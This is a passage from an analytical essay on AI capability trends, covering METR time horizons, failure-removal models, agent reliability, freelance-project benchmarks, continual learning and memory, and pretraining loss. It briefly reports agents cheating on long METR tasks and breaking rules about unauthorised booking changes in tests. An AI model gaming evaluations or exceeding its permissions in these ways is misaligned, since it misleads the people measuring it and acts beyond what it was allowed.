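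Zhao's own test gave no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For all five leading models in METR's original data, the results suggested that the rate rises, as it would if mistakes compounded. The results would also fit if the difficulty of tasks grew faster than their length. In METR's newer data, the signs of a rising rate disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed completing.

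An agent's repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this happened in 83% of sets of repeated attempts, while about 60% would be expected if METR's curve were right and attempts were independent. Success therefore depends more on the task than on luck during the attempt.

This puts a rough limit on what consistency alone could add. On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third and failed every attempt on another third. If it had always succeeded on the mixed third, its success rate would have risen from about half to two-thirds. On METR's curve, that would make its horizon about 2.3 times as long, equal to roughly five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The true limit could be higher, because METR makes only six attempts per task and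 GPT-5 may have had a small chance of solving some of the tasks it always failed.

That would be a one-time gain for GPT-5. But a stronger model has a new set of tasks it can do only some of the time, so developers could make a similar gain with that model, as the intermediate view predicts.

### Fixing the commonest failures first

Forecasters have suggested a simple model of how such repairs could add up to a steady trend. In the model, an agent has many types of failure, each with its own rate. Developers have time to fix a certain number of these types before each release, and they start with the most common. The agent's time horizon is inversely proportional to the total rate of the remaining failures.

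Developers have little reason to work on rare failures while an agent still fails often. If an agent fails six times an hour, its horizon is about 7 minutes, and removing a failure that happens once in 100 hours lengthens it by less than 0.2%. Once the agent fails only once in 20 hours, removing the same failure lengthens its horizon by 25%. It follows, as the recurring view claims, that removing one bottleneck makes the next worth removing.

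Suppose each failure type is 0.9 times as common as the one before, and developers fix the seven most common types in each release. The total failure rate falls to 0.9^7, or 48%, of its previous value, and the horizon becomes 2.1 times as long. The next release has the same effect, because each remaining type is still 0.9 times as common as the one before. Constant effort therefore makes the horizon grow exponentially, even if no single repair is a breakthrough.

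This depends on how quickly failure types become rarer down the list. The table compares that example with two other invented cases. In one, the rate of the i-th type is proportional to 1/i², and developers have already fixed the first seven types. In the other, each removable type is again 0.9 times as common as the one before, but a tenth of the starting failure rate comes from failures that developers can't remove. All three cases start with a horizon of 1.

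| Releases | Each type 0.9 times as common | Rates fall as 1/i² | A tenth can't be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 40 | 5.7 | 8.2 |

When rates fall as 1/i², the total rate remaining after s fixes is roughly proportional to 1/s. The horizon therefore grows in proportion to the number of fixes, and every release adds about the same amount. If there are failures that developers can't remove, the horizon levels off at 10. The three cases are almost impossible to tell apart after one release, but after five the largest horizon is seven times the smallest.

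In this model, if there were only 35 types of failure, each 0.9 times as common as the one before, the horizon would be about 36 times its starting length after four releases, and after the fifth the agent would never fail. The one-time view therefore predicts a slowdown only if some failures remain that developers can't fix without a better base model.

### What the trend reveals about the tail

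METR found that exponential growth fits the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line does, and has seen no sign of levelling off. That counts against the 1/i² case if developers fix the same number of failures for each release. But research budgets have grown enormously, and if the total number of failures developers have fixed doubles with each release, the 1/i² list also gives a horizon that doubles.

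Developers therefore can't tell from a steady trend which kind of list they face. The difference would appear when research effort stopped growing. The horizon would keep doubling if each type were 0.9 times as common as the last, but it would grow by only a constant amount per release if rates fell as 1/i².

In this model, progress can speed up in two ways. Developers may fix more failures per release, and fixing 14 instead of 7 would make the horizon 4.4 times as long each time. Or models may generalise better, so that one fix removes many related failures. Reasoning training plausibly let developers fix more failures per release, because they can use it against any failure that an automatic test can detect, without finding the cause of each one. If so, it would keep progress faster for as long as such failures remained.

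Another explanation is that time horizons depend mostly on training data. On this account, a task's length stands in for the number of subtasks it contains, and the failure rate is the share of subtasks the agent doesn't know how to do. Training on more examples shrinks that share. If each doubling of relevant data cut it by 30%, the horizon would grow about 1.4 times with one doubling and about twofold with two. Developers have increased their training data roughly exponentially, so horizons would have grown exponentially too.

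The first step matches what METR tries to measure. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, Rein says task length should reflect something like the number of actions a task requires, excluding the effect of expertise. The match isn't perfect. One of METR's long tasks, breaking a modified version of an old cryptographic function, depends more on knowing the right attack than on taking many steps. METR also avoids tasks that divide into independent pieces, and counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

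If the data account is right, much of the trend wasn't unhobbling, since models were learning new subtasks. Practice in programming would also do little for work in medicine or negotiation, where developers would have to collect new examples. The high agreement between repeated attempts fits this account, because an agent that has never learned a necessary subtask should fail every time. But giving the same model longer to think can also lengthen its horizon, even though this adds no training data. Longer thinking may help mainly with subtasks the model has partly learned.

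### The gap between 50% and 80%

If developers were improving agents' reliability faster than their ability, the 80% horizon should catch up with the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes both figures for the six most recent models below from METR's data file. *tdko's shortform*, on LessWrong, gives both figures for GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
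| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

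The gap hasn't narrowed. It may have widened during 2025, though METR changed its set of tasks between the first two rows and the rest. Since GPT-5, the 50% horizon has mostly been four to six times the 80% horizon. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 hours to 61, so it is weak evidence of the break in the pattern it seemed to show, and the early Mythos had a much longer 80% horizon and an ordinary ratio. Most of the ratios are well above the 3.1 that a constant failure rate predicts, and closer to the 6.6 predicted by k = 0.6.

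These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because METR reads both horizons off a single curve fitted to each model's results. The ratio therefore depends entirely on how steep that curve is. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that its tasks include relatively few that the latest models can't do, which leaves little data on where those models start to fail.

Small changes in the fit also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that 80% horizons are much more uncertain than 50% horizons. According to Zhao, 80% horizons change about tenfold depending on whether they describe a typical task of a given length or an average over easy and hard ones.

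Nguyen and Fithian's comparison suggests that the real ratio of models' 50% to 80% time horizons is roughly constant. Curves with the same steepness for every model, which always give the same ratio, predicted unseen results better than METR's separate curves on 11 of 12 measures. If the ratio is six and horizons double every four months, models can do a task 80% of the time about ten months after they can first do it half the time. So agents have become much more reliable on tasks of a given length, but apparently through the same progress that lets them attempt longer ones.

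Cheating inflates both horizons. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful attempts at tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the attempts illegitimate.

### Consistency between attempts

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from success rates. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and the customer service simulation τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times, then again with reworded instructions, with tools that sometimes failed and with data in a different format. It also rated its confidence in its own work.

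Overall reliability improved only slightly in two years, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Some aspects of reliability improved much more than others. Recent models estimate their average success rate better and break fewer rules, such as those against unauthorised changes to a customer's booking. Most models already handled failing tools well, but rewording a request could still make them fail. They remained inconsistent from one attempt to the next, and on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately trained for the aspects that improved. If so, inconsistency may be a handicap that developers haven't yet worked hard to remove.

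The way they score consistency makes progress look slower, however. For a task that an agent completes in a fraction p of its attempts, the score is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails scores 1 for consistency, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. If a new model completes a hard task half the time and its predecessor never did, the score falls from 1 to 0, although most users would prefer the new model. This may be part of why small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this pattern to large models having more ways to solve a problem.

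Rabanser and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with METR's growing 80% horizons. Models can become dependable on the tasks of a year ago while remaining erratic on the hardest tasks they can now attempt. The measures still matter to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but a poor replacement for that person. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, so they can't show whether a better scaffold would have made the same models more consistent.

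### Whole projects for paying clients

On the Remote Labor Index, an agent has to get an entire freelance project right. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, and human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose in 13 months from 2.5% in the original paper, *Remote Labor Index* (2025), to the 41.3% Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2. Progress was much steadier when measured by failures per project than by score. If failures occur at random and every project is equally difficult, an agent that averages m failures per project completes a fraction e^(−m) of projects, so m is −ln of the success rate. The two middle rows below use the Center for AI Safety's figures.

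| Best agent | Projects completed | Implied failures per project |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 4.2% | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.9 |

The implied number of failures halved in roughly eight months and halved again in about five. Most of the early repairs barely raised the score, because an agent that makes three serious mistakes in a project instead of four still usually fails. Later repairs of the same relative size raised it far more. A benchmark that requires agents to complete whole projects can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, even if developers remove failures at a steady pace.

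These failure counts are only illustrative because real projects differ greatly in difficulty. An agent might complete the easiest 41% of projects perfectly and have no chance with the rest. The latest jump also came from a single developer, since Anthropic's figures put both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

Cutting failures to a quarter corresponds to two doublings of a time horizon. The time horizon on METR's software tasks doubles about every four months, so it would have doubled three times in the same period. Freelance work includes design, video and other work that automatic tests can't easily judge, which may make its failures harder for developers to remove. The two tests are too different for this comparison to establish that.

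## Memory and learning on the job

In METR's tests and on the Remote Labor Index, an agent starts each task with no memory of the one before. A freelancer who got a project wrong would probably do the next one better, and much of an experienced employee's usefulness comes from months of such corrections. Continual learning is this kind of lasting improvement in a model already in use. Memory was on Aschenbrenner's list in 2024, and the lack of continual learning is probably now the handicap people most often expect developers to work on next.

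A deployed model can retain information from its work by keeping the full record in its context, replacing that record with a summary, saving notes outside the context, or having its weights changed. The weights are the numbers that pretraining adjusts, and only changing them alters the model itself.

### Keeping the record in context

The simplest memory is the text that the model has already read and written. The model draws on the relevant parts of this text to produce each new token, so a failed attempt from an hour ago can affect what it does now. Researchers call this in-context learning. Because the model's weights don't change, what it learned from the text is lost when the user opens a new session or the software deletes that text to make room.

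Within one session, in-context learning works well. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 long tasks. The model scored 43.0 out of 100 when it worked continuously, but only 36.1 when the time was split into six separate two-hour attempts and the best one counted. It was therefore learning from experience as well as getting more chances to succeed. A longer context also helped. On 42 tasks, the same model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a million tokens of context than with 200,000, and 4.4 points higher after twelve hours. It could save files and notes in both setups.

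A million tokens is still a small amount of context for a job. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, a million tokens equals about four weeks of human thought, but agents use tokens much faster because they also read files and the results of their own actions. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models replay a board game and typically fill a 250,000-token context several times in a single game, which takes an experienced person two to four hours.

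### Summaries and notes

When its context is nearly full, an agent can replace it with a summary and continue from there, which developers call compaction. The model has to predict which details it will need later, and the losses build up. If each summary keeps 90% of the useful details, only about 35% remain after ten summaries.

Even so, some models do better when they summarise their context earlier. On EBR-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when this compaction started at 250,000 tokens than when the context could fill almost completely, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Epoch AI has since found that only the Fable models benefit much from the longer context.

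An agent can keep what it learns after a session ends by writing notes. On a later task, the software searches the notes and puts the most relevant ones into the context. The agent may write down the wrong lesson, though, or the search may miss the right one. Even a correct lesson can do harm on the wrong kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes an error-repair rule that improved overall results when the agent retrieved it only for the kind of task it came from, but caused losses when the agent retrieved it for every task.

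More elaborate memory software hasn't clearly solved these problems. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a minimal system that searches stored text did as well as complex ones on standard memory benchmarks. On harder tests, the minimal system was better at finding patterns across past experience, but LangMem, a more elaborate one, was better at applying rules.

Developers can also let an agent's experience change its whole scaffold. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) did this on a series of text tasks and reached an average score of 76.1%, with average forgetting of 0.4%. Keeping the weights fixed doesn't guarantee low forgetting, because a new instruction can break something that used to work. Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, found that successive improvements to an agent added up only when the procedure guarded against losses on earlier tasks.

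### Changing the weights

Some knowledge is hard to write down. Patel's biologist could probably teach a colleague to recognise a macrophage more easily with examples than with written instructions. Networks absorb thousands of examples through training, so a developer could, in principle, collect an agent's successes and corrections, turn them into training data, and update the model every night.

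The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old skills. Each weight in a network contributes to many skills. Training on a new task adjusts those weights to reduce errors on that task, and ordinary training does nothing to limit the damage to older skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, traces the discovery of catastrophic forgetting to 1989.

Researchers have since developed several remedies. They can mix old examples into the new training, give the network extra weights for the new task, or train it to keep reproducing its old answers. They can also penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In a common version, training minimises

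E(w) + λ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where E is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to older tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, the network forgets. If it is too large, the network can't learn the new task. Mixing in old examples avoids some of this conflict, but the developer then has to keep retraining on a sample of everything the model should still know.

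*Agent-Dice* (2026) tries to ease the trade-off by combining weight updates from different tasks, favouring what they have in common. It reports strong results for agents that use tools or operate graphical interfaces. Google's Nested Learning, announced in November 2025, instead updates different parts of a network at different speeds, so the fast parts can absorb recent information while the slow parts preserve older knowledge. Google built a test model called Hope on this principle and reported that it predicted text better than comparable standard networks. Hope was far smaller than commercial models, so its results are weak evidence of whether a working agent could keep learning for months.

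Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think AI needs a more thorough change. They started Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from human data. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that large language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm.

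That algorithm continually resets a few of the network's least useful units so that the network always has fresh capacity. It directly addresses the way networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, which is a different problem from forgetting. Solving forgetting would also require protecting old skills, and nobody has shown that the algorithm does this in a large language model. Oak Lab's target, a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts, is far from any existing system.

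Even a complete solution would leave commercial problems. A separate set of weights for each customer would be expensive to store and run, while a shared set could reveal one customer's information to another. Safety testing would also become harder. As Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out, a model that learns after release could gain dangerous capabilities that it didn't have during testing.

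### Measuring what experience adds

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show learning, since a strong model may do well on all of them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every task. Their measure is

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

where r₁ is the average score with experience, r₀ is the average score without it, and r_max is the highest possible score. If a system scores 40 without experience and 55 with it, out of 100, it has a gain of 25%.

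The benchmark has six series of tasks, each with a hidden structure to discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews and earns a higher score for making fewer searches. The database stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. An agent that notices this can save effort on later questions. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

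These are the average gains over all six series, with the cost of a full run:

| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Notepad kept by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
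| Codex, with compaction | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad kept by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE but not for Mem0, which matches the full history when both use GPT-5.4. The figures differ slightly on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where Mem0 leads the full history 22.4% to 18.9%. The series are also short, at 12 to 120 tasks each, and keeping everything in context would work less well over a year.

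Agents often kept wrong early beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. With GPT-5.4 and a full history, almost all the gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions, and little carried over when conditions changed. On a series about medical studies, the best system learned almost nothing, though experts had judged the structure learnable.

How much memory helps also depends on how closely the tasks are related. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, built series of coding, research and language tasks in which later tasks could reuse earlier solutions or evidence, and compared them with ordinary series without that guarantee. The ordinary series barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. Gains there were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. A test made by stringing together unrelated tasks may therefore show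 no learning because the earlier tasks contained little that later ones could use.

*Continual Learning Exam* avoids this problem with 120 professional tasks, each consisting of five linked assignments. An agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would score about 46% and 24%, so these results are weak evidence either way about whether experience helped.

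### Results from newer models

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the 12 systems from the benchmark's launch. Other tests cover more recent models. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on series of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually allowing 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, while another started fresh every time.

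A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led the fresh copies by an average of 24 points out of 100, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher with experience, while the other four agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished within a point of their fresh copies. Experience mostly saved the agents from repeating setup work, and most of the early lead came from reaching a working solution sooner. Stronger models may have had less to gain because they did well from a fresh start. Experience can still be valuable when time is short or computation is expensive.

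Qin and colleagues also tested written notes separately. In one series, some agents received summaries they had written after earlier problems, including the evidence for each lesson and when it might fail. Others received summaries from an unrelated series. For three of the four models, relevant notes improved the first solutions but slowed later progress. Relevant and irrelevant notes improved the final results of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by similar amounts compared with no notes. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so I wouldn't read much into the individual figures.

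EBR-bench shows the clearest change over time. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a game obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised good strategies. Players build a deck of cards and explore a wilderness, where they can complete up to 21 objectives. At launch, agents played 10 or 30 games, could take notes, and knew that only the final fifth of their games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat from the first game to the last, far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player achieved.

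The agents failed to learn even the basic tactics. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and got about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than 8 rounds, while random play loses 3.5 cards and gets about 5 rounds. The agents also tried few of the available decks, although they had plenty of practice games in which a bad deck carried no penalty.

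Poor note-taking wasn't the only problem. When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide written by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A more detailed guide later helped more, so the small gain may have been partly due to the first guide.

Epoch AI then began to measure learning directly, by subtracting a model's best score when given only two games from its best score when given ten. At the end of July 2026, these differences were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. An outside audit had found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI declined to force the agents to reorganise their notes, and reports that more capable models have taken better notes.

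GPT-6 Astra did even better by exploiting a single card that lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, Astra got perfect scores in over half its attempts this way. The best human participant had also used the card, but Epoch AI banned it to test more than the discovery of one trick. With the card banned, leading models score above the median human on average.

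In three months, models went from seeming unable to learn to having a modest ability to do so, without any method for updating weights after release. Newer models learned more from much the same note-taking tools, as the intermediate view predicts. The improvement could have come from better base models or from post-training, and the test can't distinguish between the two. I wouldn't extend the trend far, because the game is only one task and Epoch AI now runs each setting just five times.

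### Gradual arrival, one decisive fix, or better notes

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually. He compares it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which developers were still improving five years later. The first company to make progress would release a feature, its rivals would work out how it worked, and all of them would improve on it.

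The essay contrasts this with a remark by Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, that a company that had fully solved continual learning would have won "game, set, match". Its model would improve by learning from every customer, which would attract more customers and speed up the learning. Patel agrees that this could follow if a complete solution appeared suddenly, but notes that similar advantages in the past, such as data from chatbot users, did little to reduce competition.

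A reader's comment on the essay describes a mixture of the two. In the scenario *AI 2027*, developers update their models every month, then every week. Once AI systems have greatly accelerated research, they find a more fundamental and human-like method. The commenter expects something similar, but later, and argues that with such help, 5 to 15 years of work at the present pace could take 1 to 3 years. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem researchers have failed to solve for decades.

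The commenter also suggests that developers may not need a new method, because training in enough different settings might teach models to learn an unfamiliar job as they do it and keep what they learn in a file of notes. Google Research's *ReasoningBank* gives a small example. A web-browsing agent began with notes such as "Look for page links". After more tasks, it had written more general strategies, such as repeatedly checking that the page's filters matched the task.

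For now, the evidence favours gradual progress through contexts and notes. EBR-bench shows improvement within months, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than its human baseline to solve unfamiliar puzzle games. If models can already learn a new environment quickly, preserving what they learn may be worth more than teaching them to learn differently. But many skills are harder to write down than the rules of a game. Patel also noted that developers were paying to train models on particular tools, such as web browsers and Excel, which suggested to him that they doubted models would soon learn such things on the job. He accepts that teaching common tools once is efficient, so this argument applies mainly to skills that only one company needs.

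### How one fix could keep producing gains

Removing most of the handicaps discussed so far yields a one-time gain, but continual learning could be different. Giving a model a way to remember may be a single unhobbling, but the model can then keep learning new abilities for as long as it is in use. One fix from a finite list would then raise the rate of progress as well as its level, so it would not fit the simple division between a stock of one-time gains and a recurring source.

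Whether the gains accumulate depends on what happens when a developer replaces the model. Suppose that a new base model arrives every six months and is 5 points better than the last, and that a deployed model gains 1 point a month from experience. These are the scores just before each release, with the first model starting at 100:

| | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning on the job | 100 | 105 | 115 |
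| Experience lost at each replacement | 106 | 111 | 121 |
| Experience passed to the next model | 106 | 117 | 139 |

Learning on the job is a one-time gain of 6 points if the next model doesn't inherit the experience, and the trend stays at 10 points a year. If the next model does inherit it, progress more than doubles to 22 points a year.

Notes are easy to pass on, because any model can read them. A better model will have no use for some of them, just as it no longer needs parts of an old scaffold. Changes to weights are harder to transfer, because they belong to one network. According to Patel's essay, the researcher Beren Millidge suggested that specialised agents could do jobs and send what they learn to a central model, which would train on all of it. Customers would have to agree to share that experience, and many companies treat the knowledge their staff acquire as confidential.

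### Diminishing returns to experience

Learning on the job may itself slow down. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less. By the millionth, Patel expects nearly everything useful to have already happened to another copy. If ten agents leave half of a job's lessons unlearned and each tenfold increase halves what remains, a thousand agents leave 1/8 unlearned and a million leave 1/64. The last 999,000 agents add only 11 percentage points to the share of lessons learned.

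*EdgeBench* shows diminishing returns within single tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours on its 134 tasks and 51.3 after twelve, and the final two hours added only 0.4. The average score of each model closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of that score, and β sets how sharply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the twelve to within about a point.

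The paper suggests that each part of a task an agent has solved helps with related parts, so progress speeds up at first, then slows as fewer unsolved parts remain. If x is the share already solved, progress for a given percentage increase in time is proportional to x(1 − x), which produces this curve. Several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the levelling off is better established than the explanation.

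Both kinds of slowdown depend on the amount to learn being fixed. A model that has learned all it can from one task can move on to another, and a better model can learn more from the same task. On 18 *EdgeBench* tasks where models began with similar scores, the improvement that the best models made in two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. Some of that growth may reflect greater ability rather than faster learning, because a stronger model can also do more with two hours of work.

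Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is a reason to doubt that learning would ever finish. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that needs updating. But updating need not make the agent better at its job. An agent that relearns a customer's database after every reorganisation does valuable work, but only gets back to being as good at the job as it was before.

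## How much progress since 2023 came from outside pretraining

Benchmark scores mix gains in base models with gains from everything developers add afterwards. Pretraining loss helps separate the two, because developers measure it on the base model, before any reinforcement learning. Outsiders had almost no such figures for commercial models until 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted AI companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later with Anthropic's own loss curve.

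Pachocki describes the many methods of modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling, and the published losses give some indication of how much harnessing contributed.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token in a text gives the loss, or log-perplexity:

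L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token and N is the number of tokens. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since got below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In probabilities, that is a rise from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki also points out that chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so the measure leaves out one of the largest unhobblings altogether.

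Most of the fall in pretraining loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 did little better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. The larger GPT-4.5 did better than both, but steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. On their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

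That ratio depends on the choice of lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's analyses, gives a range of four to ten times. The earlier line also averages over two different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, within about a year, and then hardly changed for most of the next three years. The pace in 2026 is at most about twice as fast as in that first year.

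OpenAI measured all this on a small sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. It tested every model on the same sample, so the sample's size matters less for comparing models than for judging one alone. It matters more that the sample contains only code. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to include, and a developer that includes more could lower its loss on code without making its models better at much else.

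The flat stretch may partly reflect a change in tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o used another, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. O'Shei (2026) explains in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the size of a tokenizer's vocabulary changes the loss even if the model's ability stays the same. Suppose each new token covered 5% more text. A model as good as GPT-4 at predicting text would then have a loss per token of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 would hide a real improvement. This makes the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o uncertain, but it doesn't affect comparisons between models that share a base model.

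### Twenty-two points at the same loss

Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) objects that a limit on loss would ignore reinforcement learning, and cites models with nearly equal loss as evidence. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures. The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
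|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The loss fell by 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, while the score rose by 22 points. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on Epoch AI's scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The nearly identical losses also fit SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model.

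GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of how much a better base model raised scores at the time. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for 0.7 points of their 22-point gap in score, and changes outside pretraining would account for the other 21. This probably overstates the base model's contribution, since OpenAI may also have improved its post-training between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

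Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140. (Claude 3.6 is the usual name for the October 2024 version of 3.5.) Only 3.7 was a reasoning model, so the three-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 came from some other change.

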